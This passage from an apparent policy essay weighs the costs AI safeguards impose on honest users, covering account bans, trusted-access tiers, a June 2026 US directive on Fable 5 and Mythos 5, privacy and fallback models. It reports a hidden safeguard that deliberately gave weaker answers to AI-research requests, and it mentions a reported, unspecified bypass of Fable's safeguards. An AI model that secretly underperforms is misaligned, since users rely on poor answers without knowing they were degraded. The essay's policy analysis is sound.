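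Nobody at the company knew why they had lost access. Staff wondered whether one person had done something wrong, or whether conversations about fertiliser had been flagged. This is only the company's account, and Anthropic may have had good reason. But if the reason was one employee's behaviour, 69 people lost access for something they hadn't done, and their employer couldn't deal with the person responsible.

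Anthropic's least defensible safeguard was hidden from users. According to Fortune (2026), Fable would give weaker answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI models. A user may rely on a deliberately poor answer instead of trying another tool, as they could after an open refusal. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

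### Locked shelves and declined cards

Shops face a similar trade-off when they lock up goods to prevent theft. In January 2025, Tim Wentworth, then chief executive of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, told investors that the company sold fewer of the products it locked up. Joe Budano of Indyme, which sells anti-theft technology, has estimated the loss at 15% to 25% of sales. That may be high, because Indyme benefits from making ordinary locked cabinets look bad. In a 2024 survey by the market research firm Numerator, 27% of shoppers said they would switch shops or give up on the purchase if a product was locked up, though people don't always do what they say they would.

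Suppose a shop buys an item for $7, sells it for $10, and loses 20 of every 100 sales when it locks the shelf, giving up $60 in profit. Each theft it prevents saves $7, so the lock pays for itself only if it prevents at least nine thefts for every 100 items the shop used to sell. The shop can test this by locking the shelf in some branches and not in others, because thefts and lost sales both show up in its accounts.

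An AI developer sees much less. It may notice that a customer cancelled, but not that a hospital fixed a flaw a week late. It could learn something about *B* by asking a random sample of people whose requests fell back whether the weaker answer was good enough, and by comparing how many of them were still customers a month later.

Banks have more experience with false positives than AI companies do. In a 2018 paper on card fraud, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues cited estimates that only about one in five transactions flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a genuine payment declined in the previous year. They built a detector that made more use of each card's past behaviour. On 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, it produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's own system.

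That improvement, like Anthropic's biology update, came from better information about normal use, so a bank didn't have to accept more fraud to get it. A declined payment is a fairly small loss for someone with a second card, and a refusal from one AI model does less harm when another model can do the job. It does the most harm when an honest user needs the best model and has no alternative.

### Who is left out

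Trusted access shifts the burden on honest users but doesn't remove it. Individuals can get only the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and people on free plans can't get reduced safeguards at all. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. A skilled researcher who works alone in Kenya could therefore fail to qualify for several reasons without having done anything suspicious.

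Cost is one reason a developer might manually check large companies but not individual subscribers. If a check costs $500 and a subscription brings in $240 a year, checking even an honest subscriber loses the developer money that year. A large company's contract easily covers the same check.

Some banks have taken the same logic much further and, despite FATF's warning, dropped whole categories of customers, a practice called de-risking. In a 2023 strategy paper, the US Treasury named small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries among those most affected, and identified profitability as the main reason. Banks could have managed the risk of many of these customers, but doing so cost more than the accounts brought in.

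The people who lose out can be the ones who need the service most. A charity without a bank account may have to carry cash into a war zone, which is dangerous and makes the money harder for the authorities to trace. An independent researcher without trusted access may turn to an open-weight model, whose use no developer can monitor. AI companies could reduce the cost of checking individuals by accepting references from universities, national cybersecurity agencies or established bug bounty programmes. They would have to watch for people selling references, but one organisation could vouch for hundreds of researchers whom the company would never check individually.

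### The June 2026 directive

The US government briefly imposed a much broader exclusion on June 12, 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't tell which users were American.

The government gave few reasons in public. Forward Future reported that the order was based on unspecified national security concerns and that the dispute centred on an unpublished Amazon paper that allegedly showed a way around Fable's safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) adds that officials had worried for months that hackers could attack critical networks using flaws that Mythos finds.

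Security leaders argued in an open letter that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Forward Future counted 76 signatories, while Stan (2026) reported roughly 100 in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Critics of the Amazon paper said it only showed Fable finding and fixing flaws, which is what defenders do. Alex Stamos, who led the group behind the letter, said he had reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose.

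If the government believed the bypass worked, a short pause was reasonable, because the main difference between Fable and Mythos was Fable's safeguards. But nationality was a poor way to decide who could keep using the models. A bypass works just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can use a stolen American account. The rule also excluded foreign engineers who protect American companies.

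On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned around July 1 with a classifier that blocked the technique that had led to the controls in over 99% of cases. The classifier addressed the weakness for all users, but it also caused more false positives for honest users doing routine coding.

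The episode also worried people who had no view on the bypass. At the end of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers the administration had approved. US Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." By contrast, an honest company that fails a developer's check can read the criteria and apply again.

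### Privacy and refusals

Developers can refuse fewer people if they know more about them, but collecting that information also burdens users. A rule that developers must store conversations affects every user, not only those whose requests the system wrongly flags.

Suppose a classifier working without stored data refuses 50 of every 1,000 honest customers, and storing conversations would let the developer reduce that to 20. Storage would then prevent 30 refusals per 1,000 customers, so it is worthwhile only if customers mind it, on average, less than 3% as much as a refusal. Many people wouldn't care, but a lawyer with privileged documents might leave over it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

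The suspicion that data may be passed on is harder to assess. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic's 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. But that order concerns vetting models before release, not customers' conversations, so the match is weak evidence of government access.

Identity checks affect fewer people than refusals do, at least while developers require them mainly for extra access. But the harm from a leak can last much longer than the harm from a refusal, because people can't easily replace their face or date of birth. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. Some users had submitted the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

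For everyday questions, such as those about hay fever, a fallback usually harms users less than an identity check, which would be excessive. Someone who writes exploits for a living is probably better off with one identity check than with daily refusals. A developer can limit the damage from a leak by keeping the result of the check and deleting the identity document. Similarly, if customers hold the conversation logs, a leak from the developer exposes less of what users wrote.

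### Reducing the burden without weakening protection

Falling back to a weaker model works well when that model is good enough for the honest user but not for the attacker. Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science exam questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the requests Fable refused. Counting those refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%, so the fallback recovered almost all the value lost to refusals.

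Falling back to another model helps less with long or specialised work. In a chain of automated steps, a refusal at any step can stop the whole job. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus by default, but when Fable 5 refused a request through the API, users got only the refusal unless they had turned fallback on. Making fallback the default in the API would spare some developers a broken product and give attackers nothing they couldn't already get from Opus. Developers who need to know which model answered could still turn it off.

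A more precise classifier can help honest users without reducing protection, but only tests on dangerous requests can confirm that it does. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a benchmark by SecureBio. Without the same test on the stricter launch version, that figure doesn't show whether the August update let more dangerous requests through. A developer that announces a drop in false positives should also publish the change in false negatives.

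Appeals are too slow to help with a single refused question, but they matter a great deal for bans. When one account in a 70-person company looks malicious, the developer could suspend it at once, move the others to a less capable model, and tell an administrator which kind of rule was involved. This lets the other 69 people keep working if the company is legitimate, and if the whole company turns out to be a front, the attackers have only gained a few days with a model they could have used anyway.

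Developers can verify users quickly and safely by relying on evidence that takes little time to check, such as control of a website or a login from a known employer. Skipping the hard questions would also be fast, but it would let in more impostors. A waiting period deters some attackers who are in a hurry, but it also delays security teams responding to a break-in. Developers should therefore encourage hospitals and water companies to apply early, so that their security teams have approval before an attack starts.
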